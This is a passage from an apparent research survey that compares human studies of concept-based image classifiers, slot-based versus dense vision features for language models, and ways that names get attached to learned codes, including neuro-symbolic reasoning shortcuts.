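Pardyl and colleagues recruited 120 native English speakers online for their user study. Each person answered 21 rating questions and 21 matching questions, typically in about nine minutes. The questions covered concepts from DisParQ, CFM and PIP-Net, a model that learns a shared set of typical image patches. Participants saw each concept as the image patches that activated it most strongly, and they didn't know which model it came from.

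In the matching task, a new image had four marked regions, all of which the model had identified, and participants chose the one that matched the concept or "None of the above". They were right 69% of the time with DisParQ, 60% with PIP-Net and 53% with CFM. Guessing among the four regions would give 25%. The detailed results put CFM slightly lower, at 51.5%, and break the figures down by dataset:

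| Model | Birds | Cars | PartImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DisParQ | 65% | 73% | 69% |
| PIP-Net | 64% | 64% | 53% |
| CFM | 50% | 57% | 49% |

People recognised many of DisParQ's concepts, but far from all. If people guessed at random among the four regions whenever they didn't recognise a concept, a result of 69% would mean that they recognised the concept about 59% of the time. On birds, DisParQ and PIP-Net scored almost the same.

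In the rating task, participants rated DisParQ's concepts as the most consistent overall, with the largest gap on birds. On PartImageNet, however, they gave all three models similarly low ratings, even though DisParQ had the highest label-based consistency score there and did best in the matching task. Pardyl and colleagues suggest that consistency is harder to judge on such varied images. Another possibility is that a concept's examples look too varied to earn a high rating but still have enough in common for people to find the right region.

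The choice of concepts limits how far these results generalise. Each task used 21 concepts per model, seven from each dataset, and each was among the four most important for the model's prediction on some test image. Concepts that matter less might be harder to recognise. The 120 people are the sample in the statistical tests, so the tests don't show that DisParQ would keep its lead with different concepts.

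The correct answer in the matching task was the region where the model placed the concept. Participants could therefore often predict one internal step, where the model would find a part, but they did not have to predict which class it would choose.

### The appearance codes that people did not see

When Pardyl and colleagues removed the appearance codes from a slightly simplified DisParQ, its accuracy on PartImageNet fell from 89.0% to 76.7%. The classifier relies on both the identity of a part and its appearance, but the user study tested only whether people could recognise the part, such as a wheel. It included no questions about the appearance codes, which record what kind of wheel it is.

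The appearance codes would be much harder to read than the concepts. Each code has 16 pieces with 64 choices for each, so a single concept has 64¹⁶ (about 8 × 10²⁸) possible codes, too many for anyone to look through. The codes also contain information about the class of the image. When Pardyl and colleagues plotted the occurrences of one concept by appearance, those from the same class tended to group together. A code attached to "wing" could therefore mean "wing of a warplane", and a person who read only "wing" would miss much of the reason for the model's prediction.

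The region shown for a concept may also leave out some of what the concept represents. DINOv2's vector for one location can include information from elsewhere in the image, as in the IRIS codebook study, so a vector that seems to describe a wheel may describe the rest of the car as well.

Pardyl and colleagues explain individual predictions by removing one concept at a time and measuring how much the score for the predicted class drops. In 25 examples, the four largest drops made up between 56% and 100% of the total. The drops are useful evidence about which regions matter. But removing a concept from a region also removes its appearance code there, so the test can't separate the effect of having a wing from the effect of how the wing looks.

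A simpler design might make appearance readable. When each concept had one codebook of 64 whole entries, accuracy was only 1.7 points lower than with the full codes. A person could reasonably look through 64 kinds of wheel, but the study didn't include this version.

### Guessing a language model's verdict from one code

In *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict a model's output. Their method, CLVQ-VAE, replaces each of a language model's vectors at one layer with one of 400 codes. A decoder then predicts the model's vectors four layers later. The decoder also receives the original vectors, so the codes don't have to carry all the information.

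The human study used 19 sentences from film reviews that a language model had classified as positive or negative. For each sentence, an attribution method found the word that most influenced the classification. Garg and colleagues then made a word cloud from the words that shared its code. Fourteen people saw the word clouds without the sentences, guessed whether the model's verdict was positive or negative, and rated their confidence. They did the same with word clouds from a clustering method:

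| | CLVQ-VAE | Clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses that matched the model's verdict | 78% | 54% |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 10 | 8.4 | 6.0 |
| Agreement between people (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) | 0.86 | 0.59 |

This design avoids the main problem with prediction tasks. People couldn't judge the reviews for themselves, and knowing the true sentiment would not have helped much because the model had misclassified about half of the sentences. The result is evidence that people can predict an output from a code, although they would be right half the time by guessing between the two possible answers.

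If people had made their wrong guesses independently, they would have disagreed much more often than they did. Most of the errors probably came from about four of the 19 sentences, where nearly everyone drew the same wrong conclusion from the word cloud. With clustering, people agreed moderately but were barely more accurate than chance. Agreement and confidence are therefore weak evidence that people have understood a unit correctly.

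Garg and colleagues conclude that the codes reflect the model's internal logic, including its mistakes. A narrower explanation is that some codes already contain most of the verdict, so someone who sees one can predict the verdict without learning how the model reached it. In one of their models, the word "entertainment" got code 137 in a negative review and code 73 in a positive one. About 91% of the words with code 137 came from negative reviews, and 97% of the words with code 73 came from positive ones.

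The study used four small language models, not people, to judge features from sparse autoencoders. The models rated how well each method's concepts supported a known prediction, on a scale from 1 (poor) to 3 (good). CLVQ-VAE averaged 1.89, a sparse autoencoder 1.80 and clustering 1.68. These ratings covered more models and datasets than the human study, so the two can't be compared directly. However, the ratings for CLVQ-VAE and clustering differed only slightly, while people's guesses differed by 24 points. Ratings from language models may therefore be a poor substitute for asking people to make predictions.

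### Guessing a class from the chosen objects

*Transparent Visual Reasoning via Object-Centric Agent Collaboration* (Teoh, Glocker and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test of slots, using an image classifier called OCEAN. Slot attention first divides the image into objects. Two networks, which the paper calls players, then take turns choosing a slot and naming a class, based only on the slots chosen so far. In the main version, they stop when both name the same class with more than 70% confidence, usually after about three choices. The chosen objects are the explanation.

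The study compared OCEAN with standard methods that highlight influential regions of an image. It used two artificial datasets: CLEVR-Hans7, which has seven classes defined by rules about solids, and Multi-dSprites, which contains simple shapes. Participants guessed the model's predicted class from the explanation alone, then rated statements such as "The explanation was easy to interpret without prior technical knowledge" from 1 to 5.

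| Explanation method | Correct guesses, CLEVR-Hans7 | Correct guesses, Multi-dSprites | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCEAN | 100% | 100% | 4.5 |
| LIME | 100% | 92% | 4.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 96% | 73% | 3.8 |
| Gradient SHAP | 100% | 65% | 3.4 |
| Grad-CAM on slots | 81% | 85% | 3.2 |

These figures favour OCEAN but are hard to interpret. Three methods reached 100% on CLEVR-Hans7, so this half of the test was too easy to separate them. The paper doesn't report how many people took part or whether the examples included wrong predictions. If all the predictions were correct, people who knew the rules could have worked out the class from the objects without learning anything about the model. The players also name a class at every turn, so a perfect score would be unsurprising if participants could see those guesses.

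OCEAN's readability also reduced accuracy much more than DisParQ's did. On CLEVR-Hans7 images without the misleading patterns of the training set, OCEAN was 70% accurate, compared with 87% for a simple classifier that used all the slots. Teoh and colleagues attribute part of the loss to the limited number of objects that the players see. They also found that the model seemed to confuse objects of the same shape, even when their other properties differed, because each slot mixes size, colour and shape.

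This confusion limits what a person can learn from the chosen objects. If the explanation shows a small blue sphere, someone might assume its colour mattered, when the model may have responded only to its shape. They could still guess the right class for this image, but might wrongly expect a different prediction if the sphere were red.

None of the three studies asked people to predict the effect of a change like that. DisParQ would suit such a test because its explanations already involve removing concepts. Researchers could show participants the concepts found in a picture of a car, tell them that the wheels will be removed, and ask whether the predicted class will change. This would test whether people who can find the wheels also know how much the model depends on them.

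## Slots compared with the ordinary features of pretrained vision models

Slots that learn by rebuilding pixels do badly on photographs. Geusen and Konukoglu (2026), in *Mask-Supervised Object-Centric Representation Learning with LeJEPA*, write that slots have so far worked on natural images only with features from large pretrained encoders. DINOSAUR, a slot model from 2023, learns to rebuild the dense features of DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, instead of pixel colours. Two patches of a dog's coat may differ in colour but have similar DINO features, so a slot can describe the dog without recording every hair. Didolkar, Zadaianchuk and colleagues (2025), in *On the Transfer of Object-Centric Representation Learning*, developed FT-DINOSAUR, which also fine-tunes the encoder that supplies the slots with features. *What-Where Transformer* (2026) builds slots into the vision model itself, but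 it too had to learn from another model's dense features. Fine-tuning it to rebuild pixels made it worse at finding objects.

If patches of the same object already have similar features, the pretrained model may have done most of the grouping. Slots would then add little except an outline of each object, and could lose some of the information in the features.

### Reading object membership from pairs of patches

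Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested whether models without slots hold information about which patches belong together. Their probe takes the vectors x and y of two patches and computes the probability that both lie on the same object:

p(x, y) = σ(xᵀW₁ᵀW₂y + b)

The matrices W₁ and W₂ project each vector onto a small number of learned directions, b is a learned constant, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. W₂ is a copy of W₁ in which some rows have the opposite sign, so the order of the patches doesn't matter. In effect, the probe multiplies the two patches' values along each direction, then adds some of the products and subtracts the others.

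Multiplication is needed to tell whether two patches belong to the same object. Suppose that along one direction every patch of a cup has the value 1 and every patch of a plate has the value −1. The product is 1 for two patches from the same object and −1 for a mixed pair. A linear probe can only add the values, which gives 2 for two cup patches, −2 for two plate patches and 0 for a mixed pair, so no single threshold separates mixed pairs from same-object pairs.

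Li and colleagues trained the probe on ADE20K, a set of photographs in which people have outlined the objects. With the large version of DINOv2, it correctly judged whether two patches lay on the same object 90.2% of the time. Always answering "different" would have been right 72.6% of the time, because most pairs of patches lie on different objects. The probe's best result was 82.9% with CLIP, which learned to match images with text, and only 76.3% with MAE, which learned to fill in hidden parts of images. Another probe, which first assigned each patch to an object and then compared the assignments, did worse, probably because a discrete assignment discards information that the continuous vectors contain.

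The signal is strongest in the middle layers. In a test picture with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat, these layers separated the individual cars, while later layers increasingly grouped all the cars together.

To see whether the model uses this information, Li and colleagues took the part of each vector that the probe reads and shuffled it among the patches of an image. A retrained segmentation network then found individual objects less accurately, and its average overlap fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. The DINO training loss also rose from 0.618 to 0.675. When they added the true grouping instead, the overlap rose to 37.0%. The shuffled part may contain other information too, and Li and colleagues say they have not established a causal link between the signal and performance on other tasks.

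### How the signal fades with distance

Same-object pairs make up only 27.4% of the test, so a probe could reach 90.2% accuracy by recognising every different-object pair while missing more than a third of the same-object pairs.

Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that the missed pairs tend to be far apart. Singal trained a similar probe on equal numbers of both kinds of pair, then measured how the probability it gives to same-object pairs changes with the distance d between the patches. This curve fits the results well:

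P(same | d) = a · exp(−d/λ) + c

When DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, was tested on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with outlined objects, the probability fell from 0.69 for the closest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart. The length λ was about 5.5 patches, so the part of the signal above the floor c halves roughly every four patches. At a given distance, the probability was similar for small and large objects, so large objects are harder mainly because more of their patches are far apart. On ADE20K, the probe recognised 97.5% of same-object pairs on objects of two to four patches, but 61.6% on objects of 64 patches or more.

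Singal acknowledges that some fading is expected, since neighbouring patches have similar features. The floor is more surprising, and it seems to depend on an object's class. The probe was 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes. The gap was about half as large when Singal used plain similarity between features instead of a trained probe. Part of the signal that seems to mark a particular dog therefore marks any dog.

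In MAE, the signal scored 0.54, close to chance, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. CLIP scored 0.85, and its signal faded much as DINOv3's did. Singal checked only one layer and one probe for each of these models, but the weak result for MAE is consistent with what Li and colleagues found.

Pairwise scores also aren't a list of objects. An image with 256 patches has 32,640 pairs, and their scores can conflict. For example, they may group patch 1 with patch 2 and patch 2 with patch 3, but not patch 1 with patch 3. Slots resolve such conflicts by assigning each patch mainly to one slot.

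### Slots as the eyes of a language model

Dev, Sahdev and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Slots*, compared four slot methods with the dense features they were built on by connecting each to a language model. Training had two stages. A small network first learned to translate the visual vectors into inputs for the language model, and then both learned to follow instructions about images. The slot methods normally used seven slots, while the dense versions passed on the vectors of all the patches. The table shows the results with Phi-4, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters:

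| Visual input | RefCOCO | POPE | GQA | CV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, dense | 65.5 | 86.8 | 61.9 | 62.9 |
| FT-DINOSAUR, on DINOv2 | 43.9 | 82.5 | 54.3 | 55.5 |
| GLASS, on DINOv2 | 39.3 | 81.6 | 53.4 | 57.3 |
| DINOSAURv2, on DINOv2 | 31.0 | 81.8 | 53.7 | 57.8 |
| DINO, dense | 46.2 | 80.2 | 54.4 | 58.4 |
| SPOT, on DINO | 25.5 | 79.9 | 48.8 | 54.4 |

The gap is by far the largest on RefCOCO, where the model must locate an object from a description. The best slot method scored 43.9, compared with 65.5 for DINOv2's dense features and 46.2 for the older DINO's. The gap is smaller on POPE, where the model must say whether a certain object is in the picture, so slots seem to preserve which objects are present better than where they are.

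Slots built on DINOv2 did about as well as DINO's dense features on most of these tests, so they lost much of what DINOv2 had gained over DINO. *Slot-RAE* (2026) suggests that as a vision model's features become richer, simple decoders have more trouble rebuilding them from a few slots.

Dev and colleagues conclude that slots do worse in all settings, but their detailed results include exceptions. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, FT-DINOSAUR scored 58.8 on questions about 3D distance, compared with 55.3 for dense DINOv2. With the smallest Qwen2.5 model, GLASS scored higher on CV-Bench as a whole, 46.7 to 44.3.

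Using more slots didn't close the gap. With another language model, Vicuna, FT-DINOSAUR scored 55.5 on CV-Bench with seven slots, 57.3 with 64 and 56.9 with 144, while dense features scored 59.2. But FT-DINOSAUR was trained with seven slots, so training with more might have worked better.

Dense features have shortcomings too, because irrelevant objects can distract a model that uses them. When Dev and colleagues blacked out the objects that a question didn't mention, the POPE score of Qwen-2.5-VL, a standard vision-language model, rose from 78.7 to 81.9. Replacing only the background's patch vectors after the vision encoder had processed the image also helped. The distraction therefore arises at least partly in the language model, so a better vision encoder alone would not remove it.

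### Whether a trained probe is a fair rival

Dev and colleagues also compared the grouping of patches directly, on 500 COCO photographs. For dense features, they used a probe like that of Li and colleagues. For slots, they counted two patches as belonging together if they were in the same slot. These are the percentages of pairs that each method classified correctly:

| Method | Large objects | Medium objects | Small objects |
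|---|---|---|---|
| Dense features with a probe | 71.1 | 79.6 | 79.2 |
| FT-DINOSAUR | 75.4 | 76.9 | 69.8 |
| DINOSAUR | 68.3 | 76.7 | 74.7 |
| GLASS | 69.0 | 67.2 | 62.1 |

FT-DINOSAUR was better on large objects, where the fading that Singal found should hurt the probe most. A slot can group patches from opposite ends of a bus even if their vectors have little in common, as long as each patch matches the slot.

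Elsewhere the probe won, but it had learned from people's outlines of objects, which the slots never saw. Using labels is a reasonable way to find out what DINOv2's features contain, and the result shows that a simple formula can extract a good deal about objects from them. It doesn't show that dense features can divide a scene into objects without help, which is what slots are for. The labels also teach the probe, but not the slots, to separate a horse from its rider as annotators do. The dense features also benefited when the threshold for "same object" could vary with the object's size, which isn't known in advance for a new photograph. Dev and colleagues report that these features remained competitive with the best fixed threshold.

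Clustering patch vectors resembles what slots do. When Geusen and Konukoglu did this on ADE20K, the clusters matched objects with an adjusted Rand index of 0.37 for FT-DINOSAUR's encoder, 0.27 for DINOv2 and 0.35 for DINOv3. Training with slots seems to have made objects easier to separate, although DINOv3 comes close without it. But FT-DINOSAUR's vectors were worse for most other purposes. A classifier named objects correctly 59% of the time with them and 71% with DINOv2's. When the task was to recognise a particular object again after five examples, the figures were 67% and 97%.

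### What a slot's vector loses

To test the vectors separately from the masks, Dev and colleagues kept each slot's mask but replaced its vector with the plain average of the original DINOv2 vectors inside the mask:

| Slot method | Vector | Category read correctly | CV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-DINOSAUR | Slot | 49.1% | 55.5 |
| FT-DINOSAUR | Average of patches | 61.2% | 58.5 |
| DINOSAURv2 | Slot | 62.8% | 56.5 |
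| DINOSAURv2 | Average of patches | 62.8% | 56.2 |

They conclude that slot encoding loses information beyond what any summary of a region would lose. FT-DINOSAUR's results fit this, but DINOSAURv2's show almost no difference. Other differences between the two methods could explain this. FT-DINOSAUR's slots have 256 numbers each, while DINOSAURv2's have 768. FT-DINOSAUR also changed its encoder, whereas the averages come from the original one. Geusen and Konukoglu's results suggest that this change caused much of the loss, because the encoder's patch vectors were already worse at classification before the slots summarised them. Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2026), in *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery*, also suspect that fine-tuning on a fairly small dataset made FT-DINOSAUR's representations less general.

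When both methods used averaged DINOv2 vectors, however, FT-DINOSAUR's masks led to better answers than DINOSAURv2's on all three question-answering tests that Dev and colleagues ran. A good division of the scene therefore helps a language model if the vectors keep enough information about each region.

### Where slots have an advantage

Slots did better in earlier comparisons. Karimi Mamaghan, Papa and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effectiveness of Object-Centric Representations in Visual Question Answering*, trained 684 small question-answering networks on 15 kinds of visual representation. Two-layer networks answered better with DINOSAURv2's slots than with DINOv2's dense features on two of three artificial datasets and on GQA, which uses photographs. With five or more layers, the dense features did almost as well. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues infer that dense features contain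 the relevant information less explicitly, so a larger network is needed to extract it.

MAE supports this reading, because its features were among the best in the experiments on artificial scenes even though its same-object signal is very weak. A network with enough layers can apparently identify the objects itself, or answer the questions without identifying them.

Dev and colleagues object that this study trained its question-answering networks from scratch, trained and tested the slots on the same datasets, and had the networks choose from a fixed list of answers. Using pretrained language models that answer freely would be closer to how people use vision models now.

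Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, tested whether slots help models handle new combinations of familiar properties. They rendered scenes in three styles and reserved 20% of the possible objects for testing. In the CLEVRTex style, for instance, an object is one of 192 combinations of shape, size and material. A network might see small cubes and wooden objects in training but meet a small wooden cube only in the test. The harder training sets contained fewer combinations. The table shows accuracy on scenes with new combinations in the CLEVRTex style:

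| Question-answering network | Training set | 256 dense vectors | Seven slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers | Easy | 69.5% | 76.5% |
| Two layers | Medium | 58.8% | 71.1% |
| Two layers | Hard | 50.0% | 55.6% |
| Five layers | Easy | 85.4% | 82.5% |
| Five layers | Medium | 70.3% | 73.3% |
| Five layers | Hard | 55.4% | 55.5% |

Slots helped the smaller network a lot, but the larger one benefited only with the medium training set. In the other two styles, slots never led by more than 1.6 points. Kapl and colleagues conclude that slots generalise better when data, variety or computing power is limited. The results support this for small networks, but for five-layer networks the claim that slots do better in harder settings rests on quite small differences.

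Having fewer vectors doesn't fully explain the advantage of slots. When Kapl and colleagues used K-means to reduce the dense features to seven cluster centres, the smaller network's accuracy on the medium set fell to 49.7%. A learned layer that compressed them to seven vectors gave 54.0%. Slots clearly beat both methods, which are fairer comparisons than a probe trained on outlines. However, the comparison somewhat favours the slot models, because they had trained on the same scenes as the question-answering networks, while DINOv2 had not been adapted to them.

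The benefit for new combinations doesn't clearly carry over to photographs. Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth connected slot models to language models in much the same way as Dev and colleagues. In one of their tests, SugarCrepe, the model must choose the correct caption over an alternative that, for example, swaps two objects' properties. With the language model Qwen2-7B, dense DINOv2 features scored 88%, while the best slot method scored 83%.

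They nevertheless describe slots as competitive, given that the models used seven vectors instead of 196. On VQAv2, a general test of questions about photographs, Qwen2-7B scored 45.8% with random noise in place of the image, 66.2% with DINOSAURv2's slots and 74.9% with dense features. Seven slots thus gave about 70% of the improvement over noise that dense features gave, with under 4% of the vectors. Both papers found that models answer less accurately with slots than with dense features on most tests. They disagree mainly about whether to expect such a short description to match the full one.

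### Whether segmentation models make slots unnecessary

Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* that segmentation models have largely solved the problem of separating objects. They compared slot methods with the segmentation models HQES, which was trained on about 151,000 images with outlined objects, and SAM (Segment Anything Model), which was trained on 11 million images. For each true object, they measured the overlap with the best-fitting predicted mask. On MOVi-E, a set of crowded scenes made from scans of real objects, the average overlap was 29.9% for the slot method FT-DINOSAUR, 63.8% for HQES and 69.7% for SAM. Neither segmentation model had trained on these scenes.

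A mask alone doesn't describe an object, so OCCAM cuts out each object, places it on a grey background and passes it to an ordinary image encoder. One test used Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background often suggests the wrong kind of bird, and measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background that was classified least accurately. CLIP scored 83.6% on whole photographs, 92.1% on objects cut out with FT-DINOSAUR's masks and 96.0% on objects cut out with HQES's masks.

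These scores depend on the true labels, which OCCAM used to pick the cut-out showing the bird. It took the one for which the classifier gave the true label the highest probability, so the classifier had several chances to be right. When OCCAM chose by the classifiers' uncertainty instead, accuracy was 86.8% with HQES and 83.8% with FT-DINOSAUR. On another dataset, ImageNet-9, this realistic version with HQES was less accurate than using the whole image. Rubinstein and colleagues present the version that uses true labels as a measure of what the masks make possible and say that choosing the right object remains a challenge.

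One reply is that segmentation models only reproduce divisions that people have taught them. Slots are used to test whether objects can emerge without such teaching, and *Slot-RAE* still defines the goal this way. Rubinstein and colleagues see no need for this restriction, pointing out that infants also have cues such as motion and depth. They argue that researchers should use all the data available. That makes sense for building a useful system, but it is less helpful for learning which parts a model finds by itself, because the labels already show the model one way to divide an image.

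*Learning visual representations for compositional analysis of artworks and photographs* (2026) defends slots on practical grounds. SAM produces masks without features, returns a different number of segments for each image, and needs tuning for each image to work best. It can also produce more detail than is useful for studying a picture's composition. The lack of features is easy to fix, as OCCAM and the averaged patches of Dev and colleagues show, but the excess detail is harder to address. *Retrieve and Segment* (2026) found that SAM's masks follow the edges of objects closely but sometimes merge regions with different meanings or split one object into several. Slot models have the same problem when their number of slots is wrong.

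### Less accurate but easier to inspect

These results concern accuracy, and a slot that contains less information could still be easier for a person to inspect. A person can look at seven masks in a minute. To inspect 256 dense vectors, they would first need a probe or a clustering method to find the objects, or some way to read words from the vectors.

Where the slots are in the system determines whether the details they leave out can affect the output. If a language model receives only slots, those details can't affect its answer. But if the slots summarise a vision model whose dense features still determine the output, the missing details may be the ones that matter. An external segmentation model has the same drawback, since SAM's mask of a dog is evidence of how SAM divides the image, not of what DINOv2 represents.

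Trying to improve accuracy can also make slots harder to read. *What-Where Transformer* uses 64 slots on ImageNet photographs, which contain far fewer objects. The paper says the number of slots needed depends more on how much information the model must store than on how many objects there are. A person would then have to read dozens of slots, many of which could not stand for a whole object.

Clean slot masks can be misleading about which objects influenced a model's answer. Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth used questions about photographs for which the relevant objects were known. For each answer, they selected the most influential slots, as many as there were relevant objects, and measured how well the masks of these slots covered those objects. Wrong answers counted as zero. Their own slot model, which learned to rebuild both pixels and features, answered 71.4% of the questions correctly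 with Qwen2-7B but scored only 15.9% on this measure, so the average overlap for correct answers was about 22%. The overlap was about 58% when they compared the model's masks with the relevant objects without considering influence.

The model often had a reasonable slot for the right object, but its answer seems to have depended more on other slots. The influence measure uses gradients, which are only a rough guide, and an alternative method gave even lower scores. Other slots may also provide useful context, such as the snow around a sledge. Still, a neat mask around a dog and a correct answer about the dog don't show that the answer came from the dog's slot.

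## How names are attached to codes and slots, and how they go wrong

A trained model may use code 25 for part of a face, and somebody then has to work out that the code means "eyes". To name a code or slot, people can look at examples that share it, change it and see how the redrawn image differs, or train it against labels or text. Any of these methods can produce a name that fits all the available evidence but is still wrong.

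### Reading a name from examples

In ordinary slot attention, slot 3 in one image has nothing to do with slot 3 in the next, because all slots start from the same distribution. There is therefore no fixed unit whose examples a person could collect. Kori, Locatello and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded Object-Centric Learning*, address this with a "grounded slot dictionary", which starts slots from learned types of object. "Grounded" here means that the entries come from image data, not that anyone has tied them to words. The model works in four steps:

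1. An encoder computes patch vectors, and a spectral decomposition finds the main directions in which they vary. This gives a smaller set of vectors, meant to represent the distinct kinds of object in the image.
2. The model matches each of these vectors to the nearest entry in a codebook of object types.
3. Each entry has its own normal distribution with a learned mean and variance, and the model draws the starting slots from the distributions of the matched entries.
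4. Slot attention refines the slots as usual, and a decoder redraws the image.

The dictionary helped the model separate objects. On COCO photographs, its adjusted Rand index for foreground objects was 0.32, compared with 0.28 for DINOSAUR. The model also estimates how many slots an image needs, but on CLEVR its estimate was off by about two on average.

Kori and colleagues displayed slots from four codebook entries on a set of cartoon faces and read them as cheeks, forehead, eyes and facial hair. The names are plausible, but examples can't show whether an entry stands for the named part or for something that always appears with it. If every example contains both an eye and an eyebrow, the entry could stand for either one or for the upper half of the face. An entry also determines only where a slot starts, and refinement then turns the slot into a continuous vector that may contain much that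 the name leaves out. Kori and colleagues mention guaranteed "human understandability of learned properties" only as a future possibility.

### Changing a unit and redrawing the image

Replacing a unit can separate things that always occur together. If the redrawn face loses its eye but keeps its eyebrow, "eye" is the better name for the unit. Kori and colleagues used a less precise method, drawing slots from randomly chosen entries and decoding them into new scenes. This shows what an entry can add to a picture, but not what changes when one entry replaces another in the same picture.

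The visible change can mislead because it depends on the decoder, which may produce much of the picture itself, as in the Breakout study. The decoder may also not use the information a slot holds about other objects, even if a classifier that reads the slot relies on it.

### Training units against labels or text

Labels seem to solve the problem by supplying the names in advance. *Neural Slot Interpreters* (Dedhia and Jha, 2024) matches slots to written descriptions of objects. For COCO photographs, each description gives an object's category and bounding-box coordinates. For artificial scenes, it may also include colour, shape, size or material. The descriptions are given for the image as a whole, so the model has to learn which slot goes with which description.

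One network turns each description into a vector, and further networks map the slots and descriptions into a shared space. Each description goes to the slot with the largest dot product, and the score for image x and list of descriptions y is the sum of these best matches:

S(x, y) = Σₙ maxₖ (sₖ · dₙ)

Here sₖ is a slot of image x and dₙ is a description from list y. Training is contrastive, which means that it raises the scores of true pairs relative to false ones. For a batch of images, the probability of choosing the right list for image x is:

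P(right list) = exp(S(x, x)/τ) / Σᵧ exp(S(x, y)/τ)

The number τ controls how sharply the probability depends on the scores. Suppose an image has two slots, and the right list contains "cat" and "sofa", with best-match scores of 3 and 2. A second image's list contains "cat" and "bus", with best-match scores of 3 and 0.5. The totals are 5 and 3.5, so with τ = 1 the model gives the right list a probability of 82%. Training raises this probability and that of finding the right image for a list, while keeping the usual loss for rebuilding image features.

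The total does not directly measure whether individual names are correct. If cats and sofas always appeared together, the model could match "cat" to the sofa's slot and "sofa" to the cat's and still get the same total. Coordinates make this swap harder, but a slot's match with "dog, lower left" may depend more on "lower left" than on "dog", because performance fell much more when Dedhia and Jha removed the coordinates from the COCO descriptions than when they removed the categories.

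Labels can also change the slots that they are supposed to name. Dedhia and Jha compared their method with training that uses no labels and with set matching, which requires each slot to predict exactly one object. The table gives scores on COCO, where 100 is perfect:

| Training | Adjusted Rand index, foreground | Overlap with individual objects | Overlap with categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 40.1 | 27.2 | 26.5 |
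| Set matching | 32.2 | 18.3 | 19.6 |
| Neural Slot Interpreter | 44.2 | 28.1 | 32.1 |

The Neural Slot Interpreter improved overlap with categories by 5.6 points but overlap with individual objects by only 0.9. Several descriptions can share a slot, which probably helps in crowded photographs, where one object per slot is a poor assumption. But in one photograph a single slot matched several bowls and a spoon, so "bowl" would be an incomplete name for it.

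The method can be useful with few labels. On a CLEVR classification task, slots trained with 100 annotated scenes scored within three percentage points of slots trained with all the annotated scenes. But a classifier that used the slots sometimes gave the right class while attending to the wrong slots, much as Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth found with photographs.

Kori and colleagues also trained a version of their dictionary on a task with labels. Learned functions turn each slot into a list of properties, and a classifier predicts the answer from these lists. The model first learned to add handwritten digits, then to subtract them, with only its final layer retrained on a few examples. It reached 60% accuracy on subtraction, versus 11% for ordinary slot attention. However, its lists of properties matched the true ones only slightly better, with an error of 0.10 versus 0.14, and the new final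 layer could have adapted to digits that were consistently misnamed. The result is therefore good evidence that the parts can be reused, but weaker evidence that their names are right.

An expert can also specify which parts of an image should be linked to each named unit. *Concept-Centric Transformers* (Hong, Park and Pavlic, 2023) adds an "explanation loss" that penalises the squared difference between the model's attention to its concept slots and the attention an expert wants. For example, this could link one slot to the patches that show a bird's eye colour. The loss controls which slot the patches attend to, but it does not control everything the slot's vector contains.

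### A wrong name that gives the right answers

Some models combine a neural network that detects concepts with a fixed rule that turns the concepts into a decision. If the training data has labels only for the decision, the network may learn the wrong concepts while the model still makes the right decision every time. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, call this a reasoning shortcut.

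Their main example is a car that must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. Suppose the network has swapped the two, so that its "red light" unit detects pedestrians and its "pedestrian" unit detects red lights:

| Scene | Active units, correct model | Active units, swapped model | Decision of both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | None | None | Go |
| Red light only | "Red light" | "Pedestrian" | Stop |
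| Pedestrian only | "Pedestrian" | "Red light" | Stop |
| Both | Both | Both | Stop |

The swapped model passes every test based only on its decisions. More data doesn't help, even if the data cover every combination without errors. Activating a unit by hand also doesn't expose the swap, because each unit makes the car stop. But when the car stops for a pedestrian, the model's explanation is that the light is red.

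The mistake becomes dangerous if someone reuses the units in an ambulance, which may pass red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. In a scene with only a pedestrian, the swapped model outputs a red light and no pedestrian, so the ambulance drives on.

A person who looked at examples of the "red light" unit would probably notice the pedestrians. A partial confusion is harder to see. If the unit responds to both red lights and pedestrians, and most of its strongest examples come from crossings with both, the name will look right. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) points out that an ordinary network without any written rule could also learn one filter for both.

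These shortcuts are common in experiments. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) trained three kinds of model to add two handwritten digits, using every possible pair of digits but labelling only the sums. Among models that fitted the data almost perfectly, 83% to 100% of each kind had learned a shortcut. The shortcuts disappeared when the models were designed to process each digit separately. This was possible because each digit came as its own image, whereas a car's camera captures the traffic light and the pedestrians in the same image.

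### When a variable matches a concept

The 2023 paper counts learned concepts as correct only if, for every input, the model gives them the same probabilities as the process that generated the data. The swapped car fails this test, but it could still score perfectly on modularity, the measure used in the experiments on artificial scenes, because each of its units follows exactly one real thing. The theorems discussed earlier also allow this kind of swap because they treat reordering the variables as harmless, which is true only until someone labels one of them "red light".

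*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) treats a human as an outside observer with a vocabulary of concepts, and defines alignment as a relation between that vocabulary and the model's representation. It explains alignment through a "name transfer game", which is roughly about whether the names of a person's own concepts can be carried over to the model's variables. This definition seems more suitable for photographs, which have no official list of true factors. It also implies that a unit can be readable for one person and not for another. A birdwatcher might easily name a code for the stripe above a bird's eye, while most other people would have no name for it.

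### Information that the name leaves out

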